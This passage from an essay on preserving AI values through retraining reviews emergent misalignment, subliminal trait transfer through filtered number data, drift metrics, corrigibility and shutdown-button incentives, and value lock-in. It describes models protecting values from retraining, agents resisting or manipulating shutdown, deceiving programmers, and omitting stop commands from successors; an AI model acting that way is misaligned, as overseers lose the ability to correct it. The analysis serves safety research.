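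| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the harm spread much less to other subjects in the one with beneficial training. This is the most encouraging result on preservation so far, because it suggests that developers can instil values in a way that makes them harder to dislodge. But the comparison doesn't show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. A comparison with a model that had the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning would help to settle this. If the length of training is the explanation, long training would presumably entrench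 bad behaviour too.

Repair also depends on noticing that something has changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow training leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity, and that simple tools can reveal from these biases what the training was about. That would help someone who receives a model without knowing its history. But they could learn that the model was trained on medical advice and still not know whether it had become dishonest, and broad training may leave fainter traces.

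### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and a model can pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how it works and test when it happens. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction. Then they ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

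In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training, and the student model mentioned them in 50.4%. The training data contained no text about wolves, so filtering out such text can't prevent this change.

However, Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by its rank. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000. The preference for wolves was strongest at a rank of 32 and had almost disappeared at 512. A preference for cats transferred best at 8 and one for eagles at 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

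The effect also depended on the text at the start of the conversation. The students were trained with a standard opening that told the model it was Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers left this opening out of the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles. The students had mostly learned to favor an animal in response to a familiar word, rather than in general.

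This is reassuring, but the paper's title overstates what its experiments can establish. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models. Companies also often run a model with the same opening text in every conversation, and the trait appears under that condition.

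Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that had been instructed to be "evil and misaligned". The trained model gave misaligned answers, mainly when the format of the questions resembled the training data. Training on numbers from a model without those instructions had almost no such effect. But the model instructed to be evil often chose numbers such as 666 and 911, so a careful reader could have noticed something wrong with the data.

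Large models show a related problem. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes attempts to remove unwanted traits from Gemini by deleting the fine-tuning examples that displayed them. These attempts often worked surprisingly poorly. The traits included negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The paper considers seven possible explanations, but whatever the cause, a developer who trains a new model partly on an old one's output can't assume that screening the text will keep out the old model's faults. Such training might also pass on good values, though the animal experiments suggest that it would do so unreliably.

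### Repeated rounds of self-improvement

A single round of training may do little harm, but the harm may add up over many rounds, as in the previous section's calculation of small losses. When an agent updates its own memory, tools or weights and becomes less safe as a result, researchers call this misevolution. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure drift in such systems and tests it on a mild case. Qwen3-8B attempted 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, and could revise each answer up to 20 times using feedback on its previous attempt. The model's weights stayed the same, so only its answers improved.

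Their Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the first one. It adds up four differences, each between 0 and 1, with weights that the researchers fitted to examples labelled by people:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × spread of answers + 0.21 × layout + 0.12 × vocabulary

Drift above 0.44 counts as too much. It averaged 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness, and answers improved by about 18%, 17% and 4% respectively. Drift stayed level or fell over time for 121 of the tasks and rose for the other 68. The model broke none of the rules set for programming or mathematics, but it broke rules 170 times on the truthfulness tasks, most often by making something up.

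This index probably does not measure drift in goals. Suppose a revised program does nearly the same thing as the first version but has new variable names and a different layout, giving differences of 0.1 for meaning, 0.2 for spread, 0.8 for layout and 0.5 for vocabulary. Its drift is about 0.32, the same as the programming average, although the model's goals have not changed. A change in meaning alone can never set off the alarm, because it contributes at most 0.38. Sahoo and colleagues also had no comparison runs without their safeguards, so they can only assume that drift would have been worse. The paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks on which the answers settled down, 27.5% and 91.5%. Its results are compatible with stable goals but are weak evidence for them.

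*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of repeated training. In each round, a company selects which of its AI's outputs to train on, the public then chooses which of the new outputs to share, and these choices feed into the next round. Both choices are random but weighted towards the outputs each side prefers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of outputs please only the company, 45% please only the public and 10% please both. For simplicity, assume that each side's selection multiplies the share of outputs it likes by *e*, about 2.7, and that the shares are then rescaled to total 100%. In each round, the share that pleases both sides is multiplied twice and the other shares once, so it rises from 10% to 23% after one round, 69% after three and 94% after five.

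Falahati and colleagues prove that in the long run only the outputs that both the company and the public like best survive, if there are any. If they have no favourites in common, only the company's favourites survive, and the public just chooses among them. Even complete agreement reduces variety, because the AI ends up producing only the shared favourites. Chance features of the first model can also become permanent. For example, if two answers are equally popular and the first model gives one nine times as often as the other, that ratio never changes.

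Their main theorem says that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can have all of these properties:

1. It keeps some of the outputs that only the company likes best and some that only the public likes best.
2. It gives both sides equal influence.
3. It reaches the same result whatever the first model was like.

The theorem is about which outputs survive, not what an agent values. It assumes fixed preferences, training without errors and data that come almost entirely from earlier models. Developers can weaken the last assumption by adding new human writing, and Falahati and colleagues cite a finding that keeping old data alongside the new can prevent a collapse in variety. Still, the theorem describes a kind of change that the calculation of small losses leaves out, in which the AI moves steadily towards whatever people select rather than drifting at random. If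 what people select differs from what they would want on reflection, each round makes the difference matter more.

### Whether present models guard their values

Omohundro predicted that an advanced AI will protect its goals from change. In most of these experiments, the models had no opportunity to do so, because a model doesn't choose between its current values and new ones during supervised fine-tuning. Some models have acted to protect their existing values from retraining, so the prediction isn't simply false of language models. But models are generally still not hard to change, since 6,000 examples were enough to alter GPT-4o's behaviour on subjects unrelated to code.

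Where models kept their values, the causes were more ordinary. PPO includes a penalty for change, standard preference data contain little disagreement about values, and OpenAI's beneficial training may have left the model in a state that later training couldn't easily change. These causes all come from developers' choices, so for now a model's values depend mainly on how carefully people choose its data and rewards, and on whether they test it widely after each round of training. The lack of resistance also has an advantage, because a model with bad values can't resist correction either.

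## Values meant to be revised instead of fixed

Preserving an AI's values is good only if those values are worth keeping. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that an AI's values will always be incomplete, because people at any one time can't state everything they want. For example, an AI built in 2026 might give too little weight to conscious digital minds. If people realize by 2050 that such minds matter, the AI may be too entrenched for anyone to change.

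Developers could preserve a way of improving an AI's values instead of preserving the values themselves. The AI might work out better values for itself, or it might let people correct it.

### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky proposed the first option in the same 2004 essay that ranked preservation as the easiest task. He rejected fixed lists of moral principles because nobody who proposed one had planned for the list being wrong. In his proposal, the AI predicts humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition" and acts on it. His definition has eight clauses:

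| Clause | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| We "knew more" | Correct mistakes of fact, such as the man's belief about which box holds the diamond. |
| We "thought faster" | Use the conclusions people would reach with more time or intelligence. Someone with a complicated plan for reaching a banana might find a simple one after another week's thought. |
| We "were more the people we wished we were" | Allow for changes people would make to themselves. Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, the plan would horrify him. |
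| We "had grown up farther together" | Predict how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone. |
| Our wishes converge | Leave options open where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. |
| Our wishes cohere | Act where many people's wishes agree, giving more weight to strong and settled ones. |
| Extrapolated as we wish | Ignore desires that people wouldn't want it to count. |
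| Interpreted as we wish | Rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that. |

Yudkowsky says three things make such predictions less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you. The distance is short for the man with the boxes, who would agree at once, and long if you would find the explanation incomprehensible.

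When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also wanted it to need less certainty to prevent something than to bring something about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Before he finished the essay, he began to doubt that such rules belonged in the first version, because they might make a flawed procedure too hard to replace.

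He called the procedure an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting point that works out what procedure people would want in its place. The replacement might be another AI, a constitution or nothing at all. So the AI has no finished list of values to protect, and even its code may change completely. The connection between what the AI does and what people would want has to survive each rewrite. This connection is harder to check than a list of values, because nobody can compare the old and new procedures item by item.

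The starting point also limits what the process can change later. Yudkowsky considered an AI that would follow each person's volition separately, but decided against starting with one. Humankind as a whole could later choose that arrangement, but individuals who started with it could not rewrite the rules for how their wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

### Whether the wishes would converge

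In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that the AI would have to predict many possible futures, and there may be no single set of wishes that people hold in all of them. He found convergence hard to imagine while the laws of physics remain unsettled. That seems a poor reason, since people can agree that they don't want to be killed even if they disagree about physics. But the worry is serious. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as the result was a good place to live. The programmers' choice of starting point would then decide something that humankind's wishes had not.

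Since the AI acts only where wishes agree, disagreement should mostly make it do less. This is safer than guessing, but Hibbard asks what would stop someone else from building a superintelligent AI by another method. If the first AI shuts itself down because people disagree too much, it can't protect anyone from the second. He also asks what would motivate the AI while it was working out what people want. It needs some values from the start, and if it becomes powerful before it has an answer, it could do a lot of damage by acting on those provisional values.

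Hibbard preferred that the AI keep interacting with people rather than compute a "final" collective volition in advance. The word "final" is slightly unfair to a proposal that its author meant as a starting point, but the two approaches do differ. An AI could use both, predicting people's objections before any harm happens and consulting real people, who can object to things the prediction missed.

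### Philosophy that nobody has finished

Working out what people would want on reflection raises philosophical questions that people haven't answered. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, the computer engineer Wei Dai considers an AI that takes charge of the universe and tries to waste as little of its potential value as possible. To know what is valuable, it would need a full solution to moral philosophy, which in turn depends on questions about consciousness and metaphysics. It would also need the right theory of decisions, or it might keep making the same mistake forever. Dai describes three approaches:

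1. Normative AI. People solve the philosophical problems first and build the answers in. But philosophers make slow progress, and the builders would have to foresee every problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe.
2. Black-box metaphilosophical AI. The AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve problems as they come up, and its builders don't need to know how philosophy works. But it is hard to test something you don't understand. The AI might also need superhuman power before it could get any answers, and it could cause a disaster in the meantime.
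3. White-box metaphilosophical AI. The builders work out what doing philosophy consists of and write it as an algorithm. Dai thinks this may be the most promising approach, but few people have tried it and there is no clear way to begin.

One commenter defended the black box by arguing that the AI's goal could be defined as whatever a team of simulated philosophers eventually decides. The AI could protect this definition long before it knew the answer, so the team would have as much time as it needed. When Dai asked how anyone could test this safely, the commenter suggested first developing accurate simulations of human brains and testing those in the usual way. Dai was fairly convinced that cruder AI inspired by the brain would arrive sooner, making the plan too late. Language models have since become powerful without anyone simulating a human brain, which supports his doubt about the timing.

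Language models also weaken one of Dai's objections, because people can now examine how an AI argues about philosophy before it has superhuman power. But people still have no agreed answers to check its conclusions against.

Another commenter wanted a much less ambitious AI that improves life on Earth and leaves the rest of the universe for later. Dai replied that the AI would still have to stop people from doing terrible things elsewhere, such as running simulations full of suffering. Others pointed out that this would require power over people but not over the universe. The smaller task puts off many philosophical questions, though the AI would still need to know what to forbid.

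### Letting people correct the AI

If developers may get both the values and the procedure wrong, they need to be able to step in. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI that tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and builds other agents only if they are corrigible too.

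Omohundro's argument implies that an agent that simply maximises a utility function has reason to resist correction, even if it knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't necessarily help. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether they prefer opiates or stimulants. It would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Penalising deception doesn't remove the problem either, because the agent still gains by misleading its programmers and will search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover.

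Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem. An agent acts, people press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They wanted a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if people press the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get people to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
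5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious method is to give shutdown a fixed value. Suppose, for illustration, that normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that people will press the shutdown button. The agent can change this chance to 10% or 90%, but doing so reduces the value of operating to 9 and leaves the value of shutdown unchanged.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
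|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent interferes with its shutdown button if it values shutdown much less or much more than carrying on. If it values shutdown much more, it might even do something harmful to get people to press the button. A fixed value for shutdown can't stay right, because the value of carrying on changes with events, for instance if the agent wins a lottery.

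Soares and colleagues therefore tried "utility indifference", a technique they adapted from Armstrong. It adds a correction to the value of shutdown:

value if people press = *U*<sub>S</sub> + (expected *U*<sub>N</sub> if they don't press − expected *U*<sub>S</sub> if they do)

Here *U*<sub>N</sub> measures success at the normal goal and *U*<sub>S</sub> measures how well the agent shuts down. On average, the *U*<sub>S</sub> terms cancel, so the agent expects the same value whether or not people press the button. It shuts down when they press the button, and it won't give up anything just to change the chance that they will press it.

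However, the agent also won't sacrifice any value to make its successors obey the button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and adding a stop command would lower the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.9. If people pressed the button, machines without the command would cause a disaster worth −1,000, while machines with it would shut down, which is worth 0. The correction adds 1,010 to the value of the disaster, raising it to 10. The agent therefore expects 10 without the stop command and only 9.9 with it, so it leaves the command out.

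A second failure involves a coin toss worth 10 to the agent for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The correction makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads.

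Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but the problem with successors looked harder. It isn't clear how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its successors obedient, since without a limit it might do little except check its own off switch. Even "shut down" needs a careful definition if the agent is halfway through constructing a building. Researchers have since designed agents that provably meet similar conditions, but only under restrictive assumptions.

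Even if an AI's values are meant to be revised, its willingness to accept revision has to be preserved. Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes this in its problem statement, which says the AI should want to keep the switch and its effect even when it can modify itself. Otherwise, an AI that accepts every correction could build a successor that accepts none. Ordinary further training could also weaken a model's willingness to accept correction, just as training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

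### When preservation works too well

Corrigibility protects against developers' mistakes but not against their bad intentions. Whoever has the power to correct a very capable AI could use that power to make their own values permanent. The result would be lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of the usual causes of political change. Those causes include the death of rulers whose successors want different things, officials who disobey or misread founding documents, and rebels or foreign armies that overthrow governments. An institution run by AI could consult stored minds that hold its founding values. Its staff could all share those values, and if experience changed a staff member's values, the institution could restart that member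 from a stored copy. It could keep copies in many places so that no single disaster destroyed them all.

Copying errors would hardly matter. Suppose an institution keeps 21 copies of a mind of 10^15 bits, and each bit in each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping every year. Once a year, the institution resets each bit to the value most copies hold. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least 11 copies in one year, which has a probability of about 3.5 × 10^−28 for each bit. Over a billion years, the chance of even one wrong bit is about 1 in 3,000.

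Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They claim only that this is possible, and such an agreement may never happen. Their conclusion also assumes AI systems that reliably serve the institution's values, so progress on instilling and preserving values makes lock-in easier. An extreme form of lock-in would forbid any reasoning that might change those values, which would end moral philosophy.

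Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that AI starts to improve very rapidly, in a self-reinforcing way, within ten years at over 1 in 3. Many of the means of making values last could then arrive in quick succession, leaving people little time to decide which values should last. Those values may not last forever, since the economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, but people could live under the wrong values until then.

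### Specifications that stay open

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues for three reasons that any fixed specification will fail once an AI is capable and independent enough. First, facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Second, some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so there is no correct way to weight them. Third, a powerful AI changes the world in ways that change what moral words mean. For example, an AI might learn to get users' consent before acting, then become so close to them that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. The original specification of "consent" wouldn't distinguish free agreement from agreement that results from a relationship the AI cultivated.

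Each problem has partial solutions, but Spizzirri thinks the solutions undermine one another. Collecting more data about people's choices doesn't help if the choices reflect values that can't be combined, and keeping several objectives separate doesn't help if their meanings change. He admits this doesn't prove that every fixed specification must fail.

Spizzirri attributes the problem to "closure", the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs. An AI's weights, objective or moral concepts may be fixed, or people may stop overseeing it in any serious way. He counts an AI as closed if it can revise neither its objective nor its concepts, even if its weights keep changing. On this view, a procedure such as Yudkowsky's could be closed too, because somebody has to specify it. The procedure's ability to rewrite itself partly answers this objection, but the first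 version still influences what it becomes.

Spizzirri also argues that regular retraining doesn't make an AI open, because it only replaces one fixed target with another. This seems too strict. Developers who rewrite an AI's principles after seeing how people use it can revise their concepts as well as their data, so the AI and its developers together may be open even if each version of the model is not. His better argument is that a sufficiently capable AI might exploit the gaps in its specification faster than people could revise it. He accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor from outside.

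He proposes instead an AI whose values keep developing through its dealings with people. He concedes that critics could say this only names a solution without providing one. Such an AI might be open to manipulation, or come to value things that people can't foresee. He replies that people could watch for trouble as they do with children, whose moral development they can observe and influence. But people understand children partly because they were children themselves. He also recognises that monitoring needs standards, which could themselves become closed to revision, and that he can't yet say how to distinguish healthy development from drift.

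### A society that gives up what its founders valued

Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Slaveholders would be appalled that slavery had ended. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to that. He asks whether programmers should appoint a "Last Judge" to accept or reject the future their AI predicts. A judge from 1800 could well have rejected the America of 2000. He expects something in any good future to horrify people today, so horror alone can't show that values have drifted.

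Asking the descendants doesn't work either, because people whose values have changed will usually approve of the change, whatever caused it. Most people now approve of abolition, but Gandhi would also approve of killing after taking the pill.

It seems better to ask how the change came about. Many slaveholders believed falsehoods about the people they enslaved, and many also said that all men are created equal. Correcting those beliefs and applying that principle consistently would have brought some of them much closer to supporting abolition. Others may have just wanted the money, and nobody can show that they would have changed their minds. The United States ended slavery largely through a war, so abolition might count as drift under a test that required the founders' agreement.

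That test leaves out the enslaved people, who didn't need to change their values to want freedom. If their wishes count, abolition looks much more like a society acting on values many of its members already held. The result of the test therefore depends on whose values count, which is a moral question. Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees, but an AI built in 1800 might have started with only the people who could vote.

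Suppose another society's founders valued independence of mind. Its people rely on AI assistants, which gradually encourage them to want simpler things because undemanding users are easier to satisfy. Every user agrees to every step, and most are content with the result. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses the term "value collapse" for this kind of shift from many values to a few that are easy to optimise for. The assistants would have encouraged it whether or not there was any good reason to want less. Many users would probably object if they learned how their values had changed, whereas people who learn how slavery ended don't usually want it back.

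This suggests asking everyone a change affects whether they would still endorse it once they knew what had caused it. A sufficiently persuasive AI could still pass this test by also making people comfortable with the explanation. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question. Until someone answers it, keeping changes reversible would limit the damage from a wrong judgement. But people who have abolished slavery don't want it to be easy to bring back, so even a society that values revision may want to settle some questions for good.

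## Whether preservation work is futile if values cannot be specified

Research on making an AI's values last may look like wasted effort if nobody can say which values the AI should have. The futility argument puts this suspicion into premises:

1. A good outcome requires a powerful AI that has the right values and keeps them.
2. People can't specify the right values before such an AI exists.
3. Preserving the wrong values is worth nothing, or does harm.
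4. Research on preserving an AI's values is therefore worthless.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are certainly true. Some writers accept parts of the argument but draw other conclusions.

In the essay that ranked preservation as the easiest task, Yudkowsky imagines a project that raises the money, solves the technical problems and starts a superintelligence before anyone else builds a careless one. He writes that this work is "still pointless" if the AI has no nice task to carry out. He compares the project to a revolution because he thinks most revolutions that win power then fail at being nice. But he thought people could find a nice task, so he had no reason to call the earlier work worthless.

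*On Controllability of AI* is more pessimistic, calling value alignment "almost certainly intractable". It adds that success would be a "pyrrhic victory", because people aren't safe either and an AI with their values would share their faults. It also reports Alexey Turchin's view that human values don't exist as stable, coherent objects, which would leave nothing to specify. Turchin concludes that safety research shouldn't rely on human values. That still leaves other things worth preserving, such as an AI's willingness to stay within limits.

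*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls the attempt to align AI misguided, since the target is poorly defined and nobody can guarantee that a system will hit it. Yet it grants that alignment research has value because much of it shows how models fail. It recommends spending more on limiting harm and making institutions resilient, without waiting for a solution that may never come.

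### What preservation adds when specification is unlikely

Let *S* be the chance that developers specify the right values in time, and *K* the chance that the AI keeps the values it starts with. Suppose for simplicity that developers can instil whatever they specify, that the two chances are independent, and that wrong values are worth nothing. Then:

success = *S* × *K*

Any increase in *K*, the probability that correctly specified values are preserved, raises the chance of success by that increase multiplied by *S*, the probability that they are specified correctly in the first place. If *S* is 0.01, raising *K* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of success from 0.005 to 0.009. Raising *S* to just 0.018 while *K* stays at 0.5 would give the same gain. Better preservation therefore helps less as correct specification becomes less likely, but it still helps unless *S* is zero.

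The futility argument works only if specification is impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that it is hard or that people will probably run out of time. Even Eckersley's impossibility theorems leave room for an uncertain objective. Setting *S* at exactly zero requires certainty that no list or procedure could work, including those nobody has proposed yet.

A more modest version of the argument survives, since a gain of 0.004 is small and the same effort might do more good elsewhere.

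### A target that people can correct

The argument also assumes that a good outcome requires the right values from the start. Developers might instead build a corrigible AI and improve its values as they learn more. Let *D* be the chance that this works when full specification fails. The formula becomes:

success = *K* × (*S* + (1 − *S*) × *D*)

*K* multiplies both routes because a willingness to accept correction must also survive retraining and the creation of successors. If *S* is 0.01 and *D* is 0.4, the part in brackets is 0.406, and the same improvement in preservation now adds about 0.16.

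| *S* | *D* | Success if *K* = 0.5 | Success if *K* = 0.9 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.365 | 0.162 |

These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured any of the three chances. But preservation can be valuable even if specification is impossible, as long as correction has a reasonable chance of working. The futility argument now holds only if both *S* and *D* are zero.

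There are reasons to think *D* is low. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik considers an AI that asks a person to approve every big action. He thinks it would be hard to give an AI exactly the motivation to keep someone around and consult them, and that even if developers managed it, that person might not understand enough to have sensible opinions. Voters already struggle to judge which policies would get them what they want, and an AI running a civilisation across a galaxy would present much harder choices. This is a strong objection to relying on human approval forever, but a weaker one to using correction for a few years or decades, while AI systems are still close enough to us for people to follow what they are doing.

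### When the chances depend on one another

Multiplying *S* by *K* gives the chance of success only if the two are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose AI minds are equally likely to be easy or hard to understand. If they are easy, *S* is 0.02 and *K* is 0.9. If they are hard, *S* is 0 and *K* is 0.1. Multiplying the averages, 0.01 and 0.5, gives 0.005, but the true chance of success is half of 0.018, or 0.009. Better preservation would raise that chance in the easy case, but in the hard case it would achieve nothing unless people could also correct the AI.

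The methods for one task can also limit the other. As Gabriel argues, the way developers train an AI may restrict which values they can give it. A training method that makes values very stable might work only for simple values, in which case raising *K* would lower *S*.

Correction may be least reliable when people need it most. *D* is the chance that correction works after specification has failed, and one likely cause of that failure is that people are confused about what matters. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that a corrigible AI would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. If the AI understood those matters better than they did, its deference would be hard to justify or motivate. So someone who sets *S* very low because people are bad at moral philosophy should also lower *D*, but someone who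 does so only because time is short need not, since correction gives people more time.

An AI might also change the people who correct it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses the term "performative target shift" for when an AI's actions change the values people judge it by. For example, living with AI systems might gradually make people more willing to let them act independently. An AI could then keep all its original values while people lost the standards they would have used to correct it.

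Finally, *K* needn't be the same for both routes. People can repair drift in a correctable AI's other values as long as it still accepts correction. The correctable route accounts for about 0.158 of the 0.162 gain in the table, so the total would change if preserving an AI's willingness to accept correction turned out to be much easier or much harder than preserving a full set of values.

### Values that are only partly right

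So far the formula has assigned no value to anything short of complete success. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines this assumption, which it calls Dichotomy. Dichotomy is roughly the view that almost every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. One objection is that different groups may divide up the future's resources, so that some are used well and others badly. The other is that Dichotomy doesn't hold up under uncertainty about morality and the facts, because someone who is unsure whether value is so fragile should expect at least some futures to fall in between.

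*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* also challenges the idea that wrong values are worth nothing. On a standard utilitarian view, the total amount of happiness or satisfaction matters, regardless of who has it. If AIs are conscious, or have preferences that count morally, a future in which they get what they want could be valuable even if they want nothing that people want. But this gives little reason to preserve an AI's values, because if satisfying almost any preferences would be good, it hardly matters whether the AI keeps the ones it has.

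To include partial success, let the best future be worth 1. Let *w* be the value of the future if an AI keeps imperfect values, and *v* its value if the AI's values drift away. Setting correction aside again, each increase in *K* is worth that increase multiplied by:

*S* + (1 − *S*) × *w* − *v*

The table shows what raising *K* from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth with *S* at 0.01.

| Imperfect values kept (*w*) | Values drift away (*v*) | Change in expected value |
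|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0 | +0.123 |
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.016 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.004 |

If imperfect values would produce a future 30% as good as the best, preserving them is well worth the effort even though complete success is very unlikely. But the third row is a serious problem for defending preservation on the grounds that *S* isn't quite zero. When specification is this unlikely, preservation can do harm even if the wrong values are only slightly bad. If drift leads to a future worth nothing, the change turns negative once *w* falls below about −0.01.

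### Whether bad values are better left to drift

Successfully giving an AI a bad target can be much worse than failing to give it one. Cederborg and Chi's *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* describes a flaw in a later version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which delegates representing what each person would want negotiate in a kind of parliament. The negotiating rules give extra influence to anyone who wants to hurt other people for its own sake, and that influence grows with the amount of harm they want to do, presumably because the other delegates would concede a great deal to avoid being hurt.

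The rules came from Bostrom's proposal for a single person who is unsure which ethical theory is right, where the delegates represent theories. They caused no trouble there, since hardly anyone believes in a theory that demands harm to other theories. But among billions of people, some want to hurt others. The proposal was fairly prominent, yet the flaw went unnoticed for years.

An AI that preserved this target would be a disaster, and drift might well be an improvement. Preservation research doesn't protect us from this, because its methods could keep almost any values in place, as in the AI-run institutions that Forethought describes.

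But drift doesn't tend to improve bad values. If the AI is already too powerful to correct, random changes may replace one terrible goal with another, as in the last row of the table. Drift helps mainly when it gives people another chance to intervene, for instance because the AI becomes less capable or stops guarding its goals. Abandoning preservation research also wouldn't guarantee drift, because an AI that cares about its goals will try to protect them anyway.

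Some preservation research is useful whatever an AI's values are. A test that detects unwanted change after retraining can also show whether an attempt to correct a bad value has worked. But a method for making values impossible to change makes every mistake in the specification more serious. The harm in the third premise is therefore a strong reason not to make values permanent early, but a much weaker reason not to study how they change.

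### Specifying the values later

Developers could also avoid the futility argument by waiting to specify the final values. They could first build a controllable AI without ambitious values and use it to stop dangerous projects or to help work out better values. This is part of *D* in the formula. The AI would have to stay controllable in the meantime, so preservation is important even though nobody has specified the final values yet.

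Cederborg and Chi think people may have much less time than this plan assumes, even if a coalition of governments controls an AI that can shut down every competing project. The coalition's members might normally be rivals, and if using the AI needs everyone's agreement, an upcoming election in one country could break up the coalition. Before that happened, they might take what they considered a calculated risk and launch an independent AI with the best target then available. Putting a worldwide electorate in control wouldn't solve this, because a majority that expected to become a minority would have the same reason to hurry.

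If people ask an AI to work on the moral questions by telling it to help "us" achieve what "we" want, it needs a way to handle disagreement, including disagreement about how to handle disagreement. A definite method would already settle many of the choices people wanted to postpone, but an AI without one may not be much help. Cederborg and Chi accept that a carefully limited assistant could speed up the work somewhat, but they doubt it would make current research on targets unnecessary.

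Delay could plausibly fail in these ways, but that doesn't show that it usually would. A coalition in a hurry might still do better than developers in an open race. The work can also be useful without producing a good target. If researchers find a disastrous flaw in time, some members of a majority may hesitate to launch, even if the majority is about to lose power.

A reader who commented on the essay agrees that current proposals for an AI's values seem likely to be disastrous, and so favours building corrigible agents that do what people intend. The reader asks whether developers can build them soon enough to matter. Building corrigible agents seems a better response to failed specification than giving up on preservation, but it depends on *D* being high enough and on *K* staying high while people are still deciding.

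### The mirror argument

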